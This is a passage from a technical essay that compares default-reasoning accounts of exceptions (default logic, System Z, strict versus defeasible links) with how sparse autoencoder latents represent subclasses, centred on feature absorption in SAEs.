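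There are two main ways to handle such a conflict. A *credulous* method draws as many conclusions as possible by constructing every consistent set of them, called an extension. Nixon is a pacifist in one extension and not in the other. A *skeptical* method constructs a single set that leaves out the disputed conclusion. *A Skeptical Theory of Inheritance in Nonmonotonic Semantic Networks* (Horty, Thomason and Touretzky, 1987) presents a skeptical method. Touretzky and colleagues expected skeptical methods to be simpler and faster, while credulous methods record the possibilities that a user may want to inspect.

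A skeptical method can yield conclusions that do not hold in every extension. Suppose pacifists are typically anti-military, football fans typically are not, and Nixon is a football fan. Whether Nixon is a pacifist is ambiguous, so under the method of Horty and colleagues it does not follow that he is one. There is then no valid path from Nixon through "pacifist" to "anti-military" to compete with the path through "football fan", and the method yields the conclusion that Nixon is not anti-military. In the credulous extension where Nixon is a pacifist, however, the two paths do compete, so he may well be anti-military.

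An *ambiguity-propagating* method would carry the uncertainty about pacifism forward and leave both questions open. In 1987, Touretzky and colleagues did not know whether a program could do this without first computing all the credulous extensions. In *Combining Classification and Nonmonotonic Inheritance Reasoning* (1993), Padgham and Nebel chose a propagating method because they held that a skeptic should not accept a conclusion that fails in some extension.

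An inheritance method can also reach different conclusions about a class and its subclass when nothing in the network distinguishes them. For example, a network may contain the class of Quaker Republicans and a subclass, Californian Quaker Republicans, about which it has no further information. If a method passes properties down from class to subclass, the two classes get the same answer about pacifism in every extension. Touretzky and colleagues call this agreement *coupling*. A method that builds each argument upwards from the node in question treats the two classes separately, so it can produce an extension in which Quaker Republicans are pacifists and the Californian ones are not.

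Upward methods can sometimes reach a clear conclusion about a subclass even when the class itself is ambiguous, for instance because a link from the subclass removes one of the competing arguments. Coupling seems desirable, but Touretzky and colleagues warned that forcing an upward method to keep classes and subclasses in agreement could prevent it from reaching some of these conclusions.

### Default logic and its extensions

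Raymond Reiter's default logic, published in 1980, represents exceptions with rules of inference instead of paths. A default has the form

α(x) : β(x) / γ(x)

where α is the prerequisite, β the justification and γ the consequent. If we know α(x), and β(x) is consistent with everything else we believe, we may infer γ(x). "Birds fly" becomes

bird(x) : flies(x) / flies(x)

The default rule for birds lets us conclude that x flies if x is a bird and nothing we believe rules out that x flies. We have to withdraw the conclusion if we later learn that x does not fly. In ordinary logic, by contrast, a new premise never invalidates an earlier conclusion.

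The definition of an extension has to avoid a circle, since what we can infer depends on what we cannot infer. Reiter's solution was to test candidate sets of beliefs. For a candidate set S, let Γ(S) be the smallest set that

- contains the known facts,
- contains everything that follows from its own members by ordinary logic, and
- contains the consequent of each default whose prerequisite is in Γ(S) and whose justification S does not contradict.

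A set E is an extension if Γ(E) = E. In other words, if we use E to decide which defaults are blocked and then apply the rest, we get back exactly E.

We can now run the penguin example. The facts are penguin(Tweety) and the strict rule that every penguin is a bird. The defaults are the one for birds and a second one for penguins:

penguin(x) : ¬flies(x) / ¬flies(x)

If a candidate set contains the conclusion that Tweety does not fly, it contradicts the justification of the bird default, so only the penguin default applies and we get the same set back. If the candidate set instead contains the conclusion that Tweety flies, the penguin default is blocked, the bird default applies, and we again get the same set back. Both sets are extensions, so under plain defaults, the penguin case comes out like a Nixon diamond. The facts include the rule that every penguin is a bird, but the definition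 of an extension does not use that rule to give the narrower default priority.

Each penguin requires a separate choice between the two defaults, so two penguins give four extensions. In two of these, one penguin flies and the other does not, although the facts about them are identical.

Etherington, who worked on inheritance with Reiter, solved the problem by naming the exception inside the rule:

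bird(x) : flies(x) ∧ ¬penguin(x) / flies(x)

The justification now requires that x could be a flying bird *and* not a penguin. Since we know that Tweety is a penguin, the bird default does not apply, and the only extension is the one in which Tweety does not fly. We can still conclude that a bird of unknown species flies, because we can consistently assume that it is not a penguin. In a network diagram, Etherington draws this as an exception link from "penguin" to the link between "bird" and "flies". NETL also had exception links, but they could only point to negative links, so its users could not mark penguins as an exception to "birds fly". This is why the program needed the shortest-path rule.

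The disadvantage is that the rule must list every exception, including emus, ostriches and kiwis. If a designer includes a default that emus don't fly but forgets to add emus to the bird rule, the two extensions return for every emu. If the designer leaves emus out altogether, the program concludes that they fly. Sacco and colleagues found the same difficulty when they tried to turn "carnivores eat meat" into a strict law.

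Rules with named exceptions can also fail to have any extension. An example is the set of three rules "conclude A unless B", "conclude B unless C" and "conclude C unless A". Inferring A blocks C, which allows B to be inferred, and B then blocks A. No set of beliefs satisfies all three rules. Etherington proved that this cannot happen if the rules contain no such loop, and that the rules of a network without cycles never contain one. Defaults without named exceptions, such as the original bird rule, always have at least one extension.

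Default logic also gives a standard for judging the path-based methods. A program should at least draw all its conclusions from a single extension, because conclusions from different extensions can contradict each other. Shortest-path inheritance does not meet this standard, and some of its conclusions belong to no extension. Etherington proved in 1987 that inferential distance meets the standard for facts about individuals, provided the network has no links whose only function is to block a conclusion. For Tweety, inferential distance in effect selects the extension without flight, without using a list of exceptions.

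### Ranking the defaults

Another approach uses the defaults themselves to work out which should take precedence. Judea Pearl's System Z (1990) is the easiest version to compute by hand. Rational closure, by Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor, gives the same answers in this example. Here all three general statements are defaults: birds fly, penguins are birds, and penguins don't fly.

System Z first sorts the defaults into ranks. A default gets rank 0 if a possible animal satisfies both its "if" part and its "then" part without breaking any other default. "Birds fly" passes because a sparrow satisfies both parts and breaks nothing. "Penguins don't fly" fails because a flightless penguin breaks "birds fly" if it is a bird and "penguins are birds" if it is not. "Penguins are birds" fails for a similar reason. We then set "birds fly" aside and repeat the test on the two remaining defaults.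 A flightless penguin that is a bird satisfies both parts of each, so they get rank 1. The more specific defaults get the higher rank without anyone having to label them as more specific.

Next, System Z scores each possible situation, with lower scores for more normal ones. A situation that breaks no default scores 0. Any other situation scores one more than the rank of the highest-ranked default it breaks. A flightless penguin that is a bird breaks only "birds fly" and scores 1. A flying penguin breaks "penguins don't fly" and scores 2. The most normal penguin is therefore a flightless bird, which is correct.

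If we add the default "birds have wings", it gets rank 0 because a sparrow conforms to it too. The table shows the scores for four kinds of penguin and how many defaults each kind breaks at each rank.

| Penguin | Defaults broken | System Z score | Broken at rank 1 | Broken at rank 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flightless bird with wings | birds fly | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| flightless bird without wings | birds fly; birds have wings | 1 | 0 | 2 |
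| flying bird with wings | penguins don't fly | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| flightless non-bird with wings | penguins are birds | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first two penguins have the same score, so under System Z, we can't conclude either that penguins have wings or that they lack them. Once a penguin has broken one default at rank 0, breaking others at that rank does not raise its score, so every typical property of birds at that rank becomes uncertain. This is called the *drowning problem*. If we added defaults that birds have feathers and beaks, we couldn't conclude that penguins have those either.

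The ranking causes drowning. Under inferential distance, Tweety still inherits wings, because no path competes with the one from "bird" to "has wings". In default logic, Tweety has wings in both extensions of the plain version and in the single extension of the repaired version.

Lexicographic closure, which Lehmann and others developed in the 1990s, keeps the ranks but also counts the broken defaults. It compares two situations at the highest rank first and moves down a rank if they tie. The winged and wingless flightless birds tie at rank 1, where neither breaks a default. At rank 0, the winged bird breaks one default and the wingless bird breaks two. The winged bird is therefore more normal, which restores the conclusion that penguins have wings.

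Lexicographic closure counts the defaults that a conclusion breaks, so its result depends on how the defaults are written. In the Nixon diamond, "Quakers are pacifists" and "Republicans are not pacifists" are each one default at rank 0, so the result is a tie. Suppose someone adds "members of the Society of Friends are pacifists" and records Nixon as a member. This adds no new evidence, because the Society of Friends is another name for the Quakers. But denying that Nixon is a pacifist now breaks two defaults and affirming it breaks only one, so the result is that Nixon is a pacifist.

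### Is it a mistake to withhold wings?

There is a case for the cautious answer. Bacchus, Grove and colleagues (1996), in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, read "birds typically fly" as a statement about proportions:

‖flies(x) | bird(x)‖ₓ ≈ 1

If "birds fly" means that almost all birds fly, and we read "birds have wings" in the same way, the second statement could be true even if no penguin had wings, since penguins are a small share of all birds. The default alone guarantees nothing about penguins. A class that is unusual in one respect may also be unusual in related ones. Many flying birds have light, air-filled bones, for instance, while penguins have dense bones that help them dive. A method that blocks flight but passes down every other property would wrongly conclude that penguins have air-filled bones.

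The same statistical reading also supports inheritance. Bacchus and colleagues describe the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's rule for estimating the probability that an individual has some property, which is to use the narrowest class containing the individual for which suitable statistics exist. For flight, that class is penguins. If we have statistics on wings for birds but not for penguins, we use those for birds and expect Tweety to have wings. Their own method treats all the possible worlds that fit a knowledge base as equally likely. They show that it agrees with Reichenbach's rule in simple cases, but they derive the preference for specific information from that starting point instead of assuming it.

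Inheritance seems the better policy when we know nothing more, because most properties of birds have little to do with flight, and a program that withheld them all would be useless for reasoning about penguins. The policy can still give wrong answers, as it does for bones. Avoiding these errors would require a record of which properties depend on each other, and neither the links nor the ranks contain one.

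An exception to a property of a class is still a member of that class, so the argument for caution about whether penguins inherit wings does not apply to whether they are birds. System Z correctly concludes that penguins are birds in the example, but only by comparing scores, because the example encodes "penguins are birds" as another default that an exception could override.

### Brachman's objection to cancellation

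In NETL, too, a designer could cancel any link, including the is-a links between classes. Brachman (1985) argued in *I Lied About the Trees, Or, Defaults and Definitions in Knowledge Representation* that this freedom makes exceptions easy to represent but definitions impossible. The title comes from a riddle that asks what is big and grey, has a trunk and lives in trees. The answer is an elephant, and the person asking admits to having lied about the trees. If designers can cancel any property, the answer is valid because the false clue can be treated as an exception.

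Cancellation makes it easy to represent an elephant that has lost a leg, because the designer can cancel "has four legs" for that animal and keep the rest. But if every property can be cancelled, no property is necessary for being an elephant. A designer could cancel the trunk, the size and the link to "mammal", and no rule in the system would prevent the result from counting as an elephant.

Brachman was particularly concerned about composite concepts, whose meaning depends on their parts. A three-legged elephant should be, by definition, anything that is an elephant and has three legs. If both parts are only defaults, the system must allow a "three-legged elephant" that has four legs or is not an elephant. It also can't recognise an elephant with three legs as a member of the class, because meeting the description no longer guarantees membership. Users can then infer little about what the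 node covers from the word "elephant" in its label. A "bird" latent that stays off on penguins raises a similar problem, since it has in effect cancelled "penguins are birds".

The most direct reply is to use two kinds of positive link. Etherington's 1983 networks already had both strict links, which allow no exceptions, and default links. In his version of the mollusc example, a nautilus must be a cephalopod and a cephalopod must be a mollusc, but molluscs only normally have shells. In *Mixing Strict and Defeasible Inheritance*, Horty and Thomason (1988) accepted that a system with only defeasible links cannot represent definitions, and developed a theory for networks with both kinds. In the penguin example, the link from "penguin" to "bird" becomes strict and the link from "bird" to "flies" stays a default, so an exception can block the conclusion that Tweety flies but not the conclusion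 that Tweety is a bird.

Touretzky's inheritance networks had no strict links from one class to another. When Etherington compared them with default logic in 1987, he thought such links could clearly be added, but he did not know how they would affect the amount of computation the networks required.

Padgham and Nebel instead divided each concept into a *core*, which holds for every member, and a set of *defaults*, which typical members also satisfy. In one of their examples, the core of "elephant" includes being a mammal, and its defaults are having four legs and being grey. The core of "hepatitis elephant" is being an elephant infected with hepatitis, and its default is being yellow. The core of "yellow elephant" is being an elephant that is yellow.

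Given an elephant with hepatitis, the system uses the definition to classify it as a hepatitis elephant. The default colour for that narrower class, yellow, then overrides grey. The system drops only the conflicting part of the elephant defaults, so the animal keeps its four legs. In the corresponding penguin example, the penguin would still inherit wings, which avoids the drowning problem. The elephant also remains a mammal, because that belongs to the core. Since the animal is an elephant and presumably yellow, the system can also classify it as a yellow elephant.

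Padgham and Nebel warn against producing this result by simply alternating between classification and defaults. The program may apply a default from a broad class in an early round, then find in a later round that the individual also belongs to a narrower class whose default conflicts with the first. If the program keeps the earlier conclusion, the broad class's default prevails because the program applied it first. This is essentially the mistake of shortest-path inheritance, so Padgham and Nebel settle conflicts by specificity in a single theory that covers both steps.

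Neither reply gives a designer a way to decide what to make strict. The link from "penguin" to "bird" is an easy case, and so are composite concepts such as "yellow elephant", because someone has stipulated what they mean. "Bird" itself is harder. A plucked chicken is still a bird, so even "birds have feathers" has to be a default. If we remove every property that some bird lacks, we may be left with little besides "animal", which is true of all birds but does not distinguish them from elephants.

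## Whether a sparse code can represent a class with exceptions

An SAE has only encoder weights, thresholds and decoder directions, with no links or rules. These components can still represent the fact that birds fly and penguins don't, while keeping penguins in the class of birds. This doesn't mean that training will find such weights.

### An exception in the encoder weights

Suppose the model has one feature for birds and another for whatever distinguishes penguins from other birds. Let their directions, d(bird) and d(penguin), have length 1 and be at right angles. If we ignore all other features, a sparrow has the vector d(bird) and a penguin has the vector d(bird) + d(penguin). There is no separate feature for flight in this example, so a "flies" latent has to work from the kind of animal. We can give it the encoder direction

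e = d(bird) − d(penguin)

and let it fire when the score e·x is above 0.5. A sparrow scores 1, so the latent fires. A penguin scores 1 − 1 = 0, so it stays off. One latent now holds both the default and its exception.

A further term handles an exception to the exception. Suppose that penguins in cartoons can fly, and that the model has a feature for cartoons at right angles to the other two. Adding d(cartoon) to the encoder direction brings a cartoon penguin's score back up to 1. Unfortunately, it also gives a cartoon teapot a score of 1. Smaller weights solve this:

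| Input | Features present | Score with weights 1, −1, 1 | Score with weights 1, −0.8, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sparrow | bird | 1 | 1 |
| penguin | bird, penguin | 0 | 0.2 |
| cartoon penguin | bird, penguin, cartoon | 1 | 0.6 |
| cartoon teapot | cartoon | 1 (wrong) | 0.4 |

With the smaller weights, all four inputs fall on the correct side of 0.5, but two of them are only 0.1 away from it. If the teapot's vector also contained a feature that overlapped with d(bird) by 0.15, as close neighbours did in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, its score would rise to 0.55 and the latent would wrongly fire. A latent can therefore represent nested exceptions, but with margins this small, superposition can easily cause errors.

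If the latent with the original weights, d(bird) − d(penguin), and a threshold of 0.5 is labeled "bird", it still fires on sparrows but its failure to fire on penguins is now a missed subclass. The same weights and threshold are correct for "flies", so we can't determine which concept the latent is for from the encoder weights alone.

The gap may not show up in the reconstruction error either. Suppose the "bird" latent has the decoder direction d(bird) and a "penguin" latent has d(bird) + d(penguin). The "bird" latent then reconstructs the sparrow and the "penguin" latent reconstructs the penguin, both without error. This is feature absorption. It needs only one active latent for a penguin where the correct code needs two, so training for sparsity tends to favour it.

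### What non-negative activations rule out

Latent activations are never negative, so a "penguin" latent cannot take the value −1 to cancel another latent. It also cannot switch off the "flies" latent, because a standard SAE computes each latent's score directly from x, not from other latents. Latents do compete in a TopK SAE, but the competition does not favour the more specific concept. An SAE of either kind can therefore represent an exception only in the general latent's encoder weights or in the decoder direction of an additional latent.

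Like the named exceptions in Etherington's default rules, the encoder version has the disadvantage that each exception must be added separately. The "flies" latent needs a negative weight for emus, ostriches and kiwis too, unless the model has a direction that all flightless birds share.

For the decoder version, suppose the model does have a flight feature, and the general latent's decoder direction is d(bird) + d(flies) because most birds fly. This latent fires on penguins and wrongly adds flight to the reconstruction. A "penguin" latent with the decoder direction d(penguin) − d(flies) can remove it again:

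[d(bird) + d(flies)] + [d(penguin) − d(flies)] = d(bird) + d(penguin)

Both activations are positive, and the minus sign is in the decoder direction, which can point anywhere. The "penguin" latent corresponds to the link penguin ↛ flies in an inheritance network, and the general latent still fires on every penguin.

The disadvantage is that the list of active latents is misleading on its own. It includes a latent for flying birds, and only the sum of the decoder directions shows that the penguin doesn't fly. Switching off the "penguin" latent to study its effect would remove the penguin from the reconstruction but also add flight.

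### Whether models arrange concepts this way

The examples assume that d(penguin) is at right angles to d(bird). Park and colleagues derived this arrangement from a requirement on what a concept's vector should do: adding it should change the probability of that concept and leave unrelated concepts alone. Changing a mammal into a bird, for example, should not affect whether the model is talking about an animal. In Park and colleagues' theorem, the vector of the broader concept is at right angles to the difference between the narrower concept's vector and its own. Writing ℓ for these vectors, whose lengths also carry meaning, we get

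ℓ(bird) · (ℓ(penguin) − ℓ(bird)) = 0, so ℓ(bird) · ℓ(penguin) = ‖ℓ(bird)‖²

The penguin vector therefore has the same projection onto the bird direction as the bird vector does. If this held exactly, a latent with encoder direction ℓ(bird) and a threshold at half that projection would fire on every kind of bird.

The theorem concerns unembedding vectors, which the model uses in its last step to score each possible next token. It also requires a particular way of measuring angles. Park and colleagues first "whiten" the vectors, shifting and rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions. In their WordNet tests, the whitened vectors showed the predicted right angles.

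Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues challenged this evidence in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They ran the same code on emotions and found that joy was at right angles to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. They also found the same geometry for five nonsense categories, each filled with about a hundred random objects, and even for randomly generated unembedding vectors.

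Golechha and colleagues' explanation is that whitening pushes vectors towards right angles, and that random vectors in a large space are nearly at right angles anyway. In Gemma 2B's 2,048 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random vectors is typically about 1/√2048, or 0.02. They illustrate this with a made-up class, "blegg", that contains the tokens a, b and c. If the token vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, and the class vector is their average, then the dot product of a's vector with the class vector and the squared length of the class vector are both 1/3. The theorem's relation therefore holds even though the class is meaningless. It fails if the class vector is the sum of the token vectors, which is what Golechha and colleagues use.

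Park and colleagues compared their results with a shuffled baseline, and Nava and Wyart found that the right angles disappear when each concept is paired with a random parent. These controls don't show that the model learned the class, because a nonsense category would pass the same test. Any class vector that is close to the average of its members' vectors will overlap with them. The result is therefore consistent with a "bird" direction that covers penguins, but it is weak evidence that the model learned one. A stronger test would be to estimate the direction without penguins and then check how penguins score on it.

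Nava and Wyart give a reason to expect at least an approximate version of this in trained models. They assume that words closer together in WordNet appear near each other more often, and they confirmed that this holds on average. Under this assumption, they proved that the main directions of variation in word vectors should separate broad classes first, such as plants from animals, and narrower ones later, such as birds from fish. Gemma's unembedding vectors matched this prediction much better than shuffled ones.

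These studies did not examine the intermediate layers that SAEs usually work on, but *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) did, in four Llama and Qwen models. It fitted a linear map from a narrow concept's vector to its parent's on some branches of a hierarchy and tested the map on others. For organisms, the method picked the right parent for 75 to 90 per cent of test items, depending on the model. Shuffling the parent labels reduced accuracy to below 2 per cent across all five subject areas.

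They also tried to change the model's answer by subtracting the current parent's vector and adding another parent's. For organisms, this worked between 12 and 65 per cent of the time, so information that a linear method can recover does not always control what the model predicts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method correctly placed dolphins under cetaceans but then wrongly placed them under fish. If a "mammal" latent stayed off for dolphins in that model, the cause might be the model's representation rather than the SAE.

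### Which classes a latent can separate

Right angles are convenient but not necessary. Whether latents can pick out a class generally depends on where its members lie relative to other inputs. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a set of inputs C and ask when ReLU latents can fire on all of C and on none of the remaining inputs D.

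A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary. If it fires on two vectors, it also fires on every vector on the line between them. The answer therefore depends on the *convex hull* of a set, written Conv, which contains every weighted average of its members. For a finite set of inputs, the conditions are:

- One latent can separate C from D exactly when Conv(C) and Conv(D) have no point in common.
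- A group of latents, which counts as detecting C only when all of them fire, can separate C from D exactly when Conv(C) contains no member of D.

The condition for a group of latents is easier to meet because each latent can exclude a different part of D. Suppose that in some stories every bird's ability to fly is reversed, and d(reversed) is the feature for such stories. The flying birds are ordinary sparrows, with the vector d(bird), and reversed penguins, with d(bird) + d(penguin) + d(reversed). The flightless birds are ordinary penguins and reversed sparrows. Both pairs have the same average, d(bird) + ½d(penguin) + ½d(reversed), so their convex hulls meet and no single latent can separate them.

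Two latents together can represent the birds that fly. With a threshold of 0.5, a latent with encoder direction d(bird) − d(penguin) + d(reversed) fires on every bird except the ordinary penguins, and one with direction d(bird) + d(penguin) − d(reversed) fires on every bird except the reversed sparrows. Both fire on a bird exactly when it flies. An auditor who looked at only one of the latents would struggle to label it.

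Zhang and colleagues observed a similar effect in small SAEs trained on clusters of points in two dimensions. One ReLU latent perfectly identified a cluster at the edge. For a cluster surrounded by others, the best single latent had an F1 of 0.405, while seven latents together reached 0.887. In SAEs trained on real images and reviews, more than one latent was needed for the best ReLU score on 13 of 15 concepts.

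Some classes cannot be represented by any number of ReLU latents, and a class with one subclass removed may be one of them. For example, a "flies" latent must detect "birds other than penguins" if penguins are the only exception. If the penguin vector were the average of the duck and ostrich vectors, any group of latents that fired on both ducks and ostriches would also fire on penguins. Conversely, Zhang and colleagues warn that extra latents may not help to separate a child concept from the rest of its parent, because other members of the parent can lie inside the child's convex hull.

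This may be uncommon in practice. Golechha and colleagues point out that a random vector in a space with thousands of dimensions almost never lies in the convex hull of other random vectors. But vectors for related animals are not random, and inputs that latents can separate in a small sample may overlap in a larger one.

One latent can separate all birds, penguins included, from everything else exactly when a linear probe can, because a ReLU latent with the probe's weights and threshold would fire on the same inputs the probe accepts. If such a probe exists, the geometry of the activations can't explain why a latent misses a subclass. The geometry makes errors unavoidable only if birds and non-birds overlap, for instance because some penguin vectors lie among those for seals.

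These are all existence results. Zhang and colleagues choose the encoder weights freely and use as many latents as they need, and they state that their theorems do not show whether training would find those latents. The theorems also do not require the latents to reconstruct the activation vector or keep L0 low. They apply only to ReLU latents, because competition between latents can give a TopK latent a firing region that isn't convex.

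### Reading a hierarchy from the latents

We can also start from an SAE that someone has already trained and ask which classes its latents distinguish. Suppose it has three latents and we test it on three inputs:

| Input | "animal" | "bird" | "penguin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| sparrow | on | on | off |
| penguin | on | off | on |
| elephant | on | off | off |

The SAE's best description of birds is the set of latents that fire on both the sparrow and the penguin. Only "animal" fires on both, and it also fires on the elephant, so no combination of active latents covers both birds without also covering the elephant. If the "bird" latent also fired on the penguin, the description would be "animal" and "bird", which fire together only on the sparrow and the penguin.

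Zhang and colleagues use this two-step procedure to build a *concept lattice*. Each element pairs a set of inputs with a set of latents. The set of latents contains every latent that fires on all of the inputs, and the set of inputs contains every input on which all of the latents fire. One element is below another if its set of inputs is a subset of the other's, so an element for penguins would be below an element for birds.

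A latent that fires on all birds must fire on all penguins, so is-a relations always hold in the lattice. In feature absorption, the label is wrong because the latent called "bird" does not fire on all birds.

Such structures match human hierarchies poorly in real SAEs. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B using the first letters of words, where the hierarchy is strict because every word that starts with "st" also starts with "s". For each prefix, they chose the most selective latent that fired on at least 70 per cent of its words. The latent's firing region closely matched the letter in only 5 per cent of cases. The region for "b", for example, also included "getBean" and "listBox". Of 58,104 pairs in which one prefix extends another, only 0.8 per cent had the narrower region strictly inside the broader one, and in 39 per cent both prefixes had the same region.

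A hierarchy among latents can also appear where the data have none. In another experiment, with overlapping clusters that had no parent-child labels, the regions for inner clusters contained 92 to 95 per cent of their outer neighbours, while the regions for outer clusters contained 70 to 73 per cent of their inner neighbours. So one latent may fire wherever another does simply because of where the two groups of vectors lie.

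### Networks as collections of defaults

Long before SAEs existed, researchers asked whether neural networks could hold defaults. Balkenius and Gärdenfors (1991) studied networks whose units influence each other until their activity settles, and treated the settled pattern as the network's conclusions. Such a network can settle into a pattern that includes "flies" when given "bird" alone, but into one without "flies" when given both "bird" and "penguin". They showed that such inferences obey several accepted rules for reasoning with defaults. Leitgeb's inhibition nets (2001) have connections that block other connections. An active "penguin" unit can block the connection from "bird" to "flies" while "bird" stays active, much like an exception link in Etherington's networks. Leitgeb proved that these nets' inferences correspond to established systems of default logic.

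These proofs do not apply directly to SAEs, because both kinds of network depend on connections between the units that represent concepts. A standard SAE has no such connections and computes all its latents in a single step, so it cannot infer that Tweety is a penguin, therefore a bird, and therefore winged. The language model has to make these inferences in earlier layers, and the SAE can only detect the results in x.

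Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2020), in *Weighted defeasible knowledge bases and a multipreference semantics*, developed an approach that fits SAEs better. They attach a number to each default and measure how typical an individual is of a class by adding up the numbers for the properties it has. Their later paper, *An ASP approach for reasoning on neural networks* (2022), includes an example with birds:

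| Class | Weights of typical properties |
|---|---|
| bird | flies +20, has wings +50, has feathers +50 |
| penguin | is a bird +100, flies −70, is black +50 |

Reddy is a red bird that flies and has wings and feathers, which gives a bird score of 20 + 50 + 50 = 120. Opus has wings and feathers but doesn't fly, so his bird score is 100. Opus is also a bird to degree 0.8 and black to degree 0.8, which gives him a penguin score of 80 + 40 = 120, while Reddy's is 100 − 70 = 30. Not flying makes Opus a slightly less typical bird, but he still counts as a bird and still has wings.

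A unit in a neural network also adds up weighted inputs, so Giordano and Theseider Dupré treat each unit as a concept and each incoming connection as a weighted default about it. They applied this to a small trained network that classifies robots from 17 yes-or-no inputs. Using a logic program, they confirmed that the network's typical positive cases satisfied the intended rule that the robot has a red jacket or that its head and body have the same shape.

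We can analyse an SAE's encoder in the same way. Since x is a sum of feature directions, a latent's score is a constant plus the sum, over all features, of the feature's strength times e·d(feature). The weight of "penguin" in that score is e·d(penguin), which an auditor can compute after estimating the direction that distinguishes penguins from other birds. A clearly negative value suggests that the encoder contains an exception for penguins. This would be correct for a "flies" latent, but for a "bird" latent it would be a reason to test the latent on penguins.

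The analysis is limited because a latent's own weights do not show how it competes with other latents in a TopK SAE. Giordano, Gliozzi and Theseider Dupré (2021) also state in *From Common Sense Reasoning to Neural Network Models through Multiple Preferences* that they describe a network after training, not how it learned. Their approach therefore does not show how often training produces an unwanted exception.

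It does, however, clarify precisely how the set reading of "bird" differs from the typical-member reading. The typical birds are the inputs on which the "bird" latent fires most strongly, so a latent that never fires on penguins can still pass every check on typical birds, such as whether they have feathers. It fails only when we check that every penguin is a bird.

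## Why training for sparsity drops subclasses

Feature absorption lets a sparse autoencoder use one fewer active latent without making the reconstruction worse. Chanin and colleagues showed that training produces absorption in a toy model small enough to check by hand.

### Two codes for a penguin

Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty on 100 million artificial inputs. The data contained four features, whose directions were orthogonal unit vectors in a 50-dimensional space. The first feature was present on 25 per cent of inputs and the other three on 5 per cent each, and each had strength 1 whenever it was present. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly.

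They then let the second feature occur only together with the first, keeping its overall rate at 5 per cent. If the first feature is "bird" and the second is "penguin", 5 per cent of inputs contain a penguin, 20 per cent contain some other bird, and 75 per cent contain neither. The SAE still recovered the two unrelated features, but its "bird" latent stopped firing on penguins. The table compares this absorbed code with the faithful one.

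| Input | Share of inputs | Faithful code | Absorbed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| other bird | 0.20 | "bird" 1 | "bird" 1 |
| penguin | 0.05 | "bird" 1, "penguin" 1 | "penguin" 1.41 |
| neither | 0.75 | none | none |

Both codes reconstruct every input exactly. The faithful code uses 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 active latents per input on average, and the absorbed code uses 0.25. (The two unrelated features add the same amount to both.)

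An L1 penalty grows with the size of the activations, so we also need to know how large they are. In the absorbed code, the "penguin" latent has to add d(bird) + d(penguin) by itself, and this sum has length √2. Designers usually fix decoder directions at length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder directions. With the length fixed, the "penguin" activation must be √2 ≈ 1.41. The average L1 penalty is then 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41 ≈ 0.271, compared with 0.30 for the faithful code.

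The trained SAE had the following weights, up to scale:

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| "bird" | d(bird) − d(penguin) | d(bird) |
| "penguin" | d(penguin) | d(bird) + d(penguin) |

The exception for penguins is only in the encoder, so comparing the "bird" latent's decoder direction with a linear probe for birds would not reveal it.

### Why every step towards absorption pays

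Chanin and colleagues also proved that the absorbed code has a lower loss. They consider a family of SAEs with a parameter δ between 0 and 1. The encoder direction of the "bird" latent is d(bird) − δ·d(penguin), and the decoder direction of the "penguin" latent is d(penguin) + δ·d(bird). The other two directions stay as they are in the faithful code. On a penguin, the "bird" latent has an activation of 1 − δ and the "penguin" latent has an activation of 1. The reconstruction is

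(1 − δ)·d(bird) + [d(penguin) + δ·d(bird)] = d(bird) + d(penguin)

The reconstruction is exact for every δ, so only the penalty changes. If p is the share of inputs with a penguin and q the share with another bird, the average L1 penalty is p(2 − δ) + q. This falls steadily as δ rises, so the faithful code (δ = 0) has the highest penalty in the family.

The proof lets the decoder direction of the "penguin" latent grow longer than 1 without charge, which exaggerates the saving. With decoder directions of length 1, the cost on a penguin is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which also falls all the way from δ = 0 to δ = 1. The conclusion therefore survives with a smaller saving:

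| δ | "bird" activation on a penguin | Active latents per input | L1 cost in the proof | L1 cost with unit decoder directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.275 | 0.281 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.271 |

An L1 penalty decreases with each small step towards absorption, so gradient descent can reach it gradually. The number of active latents falls only at the last step, when the "bird" latent's activation on penguins reaches zero.

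The saving is proportional to p, the rate of the subclass, and does not depend on how common other birds are. The pressure to drop a subclass is therefore strongest for common subclasses that have their own latents. Suppose sparrows, robins and penguins each appear on 5 per cent of inputs, never together, and each has a latent. Another 10 per cent of inputs contain only other birds. If all three latents absorb the bird direction, the "bird" latent fires only on that 10 per cent. Its recall is then 40 per cent, and "other birds" would be a more accurate label.

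A hierarchy matters because it reduces the number of ways features can combine. Two independent features can appear in three combinations (the first alone, the second alone, or both), so two latents are too few to give each combination its own. A class and its subclass can appear in only two, "bird" alone and "bird with penguin", so two latents can cover both with one active at a time.

### Relaxing the assumptions

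Real features vary in strength. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the parent feature vary around 1, the "bird" latent became weak on penguins instead of always silent:

| Strength of "bird" | Strength of "penguin" | "bird" latent | "penguin" latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

They call this *partial absorption*. The "penguin" latent can only add a fixed proportion of d(bird), so it cannot follow changes in the strength of the "bird" feature. From the table we can work out that it adds about 0.78 units. The "bird" latent supplies what is missing, 0.22 when the true strength is 1.00 and 0.12 when it is 0.90. At 0.75 nothing is missing, and the latent is silent. An auditor would see a "bird" latent that fires faintly on some penguin texts and not at all on others, although the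 model represents a bird in all of them. (In the related pattern of soft absorption, the general latent weakens as the specific one strengthens.)

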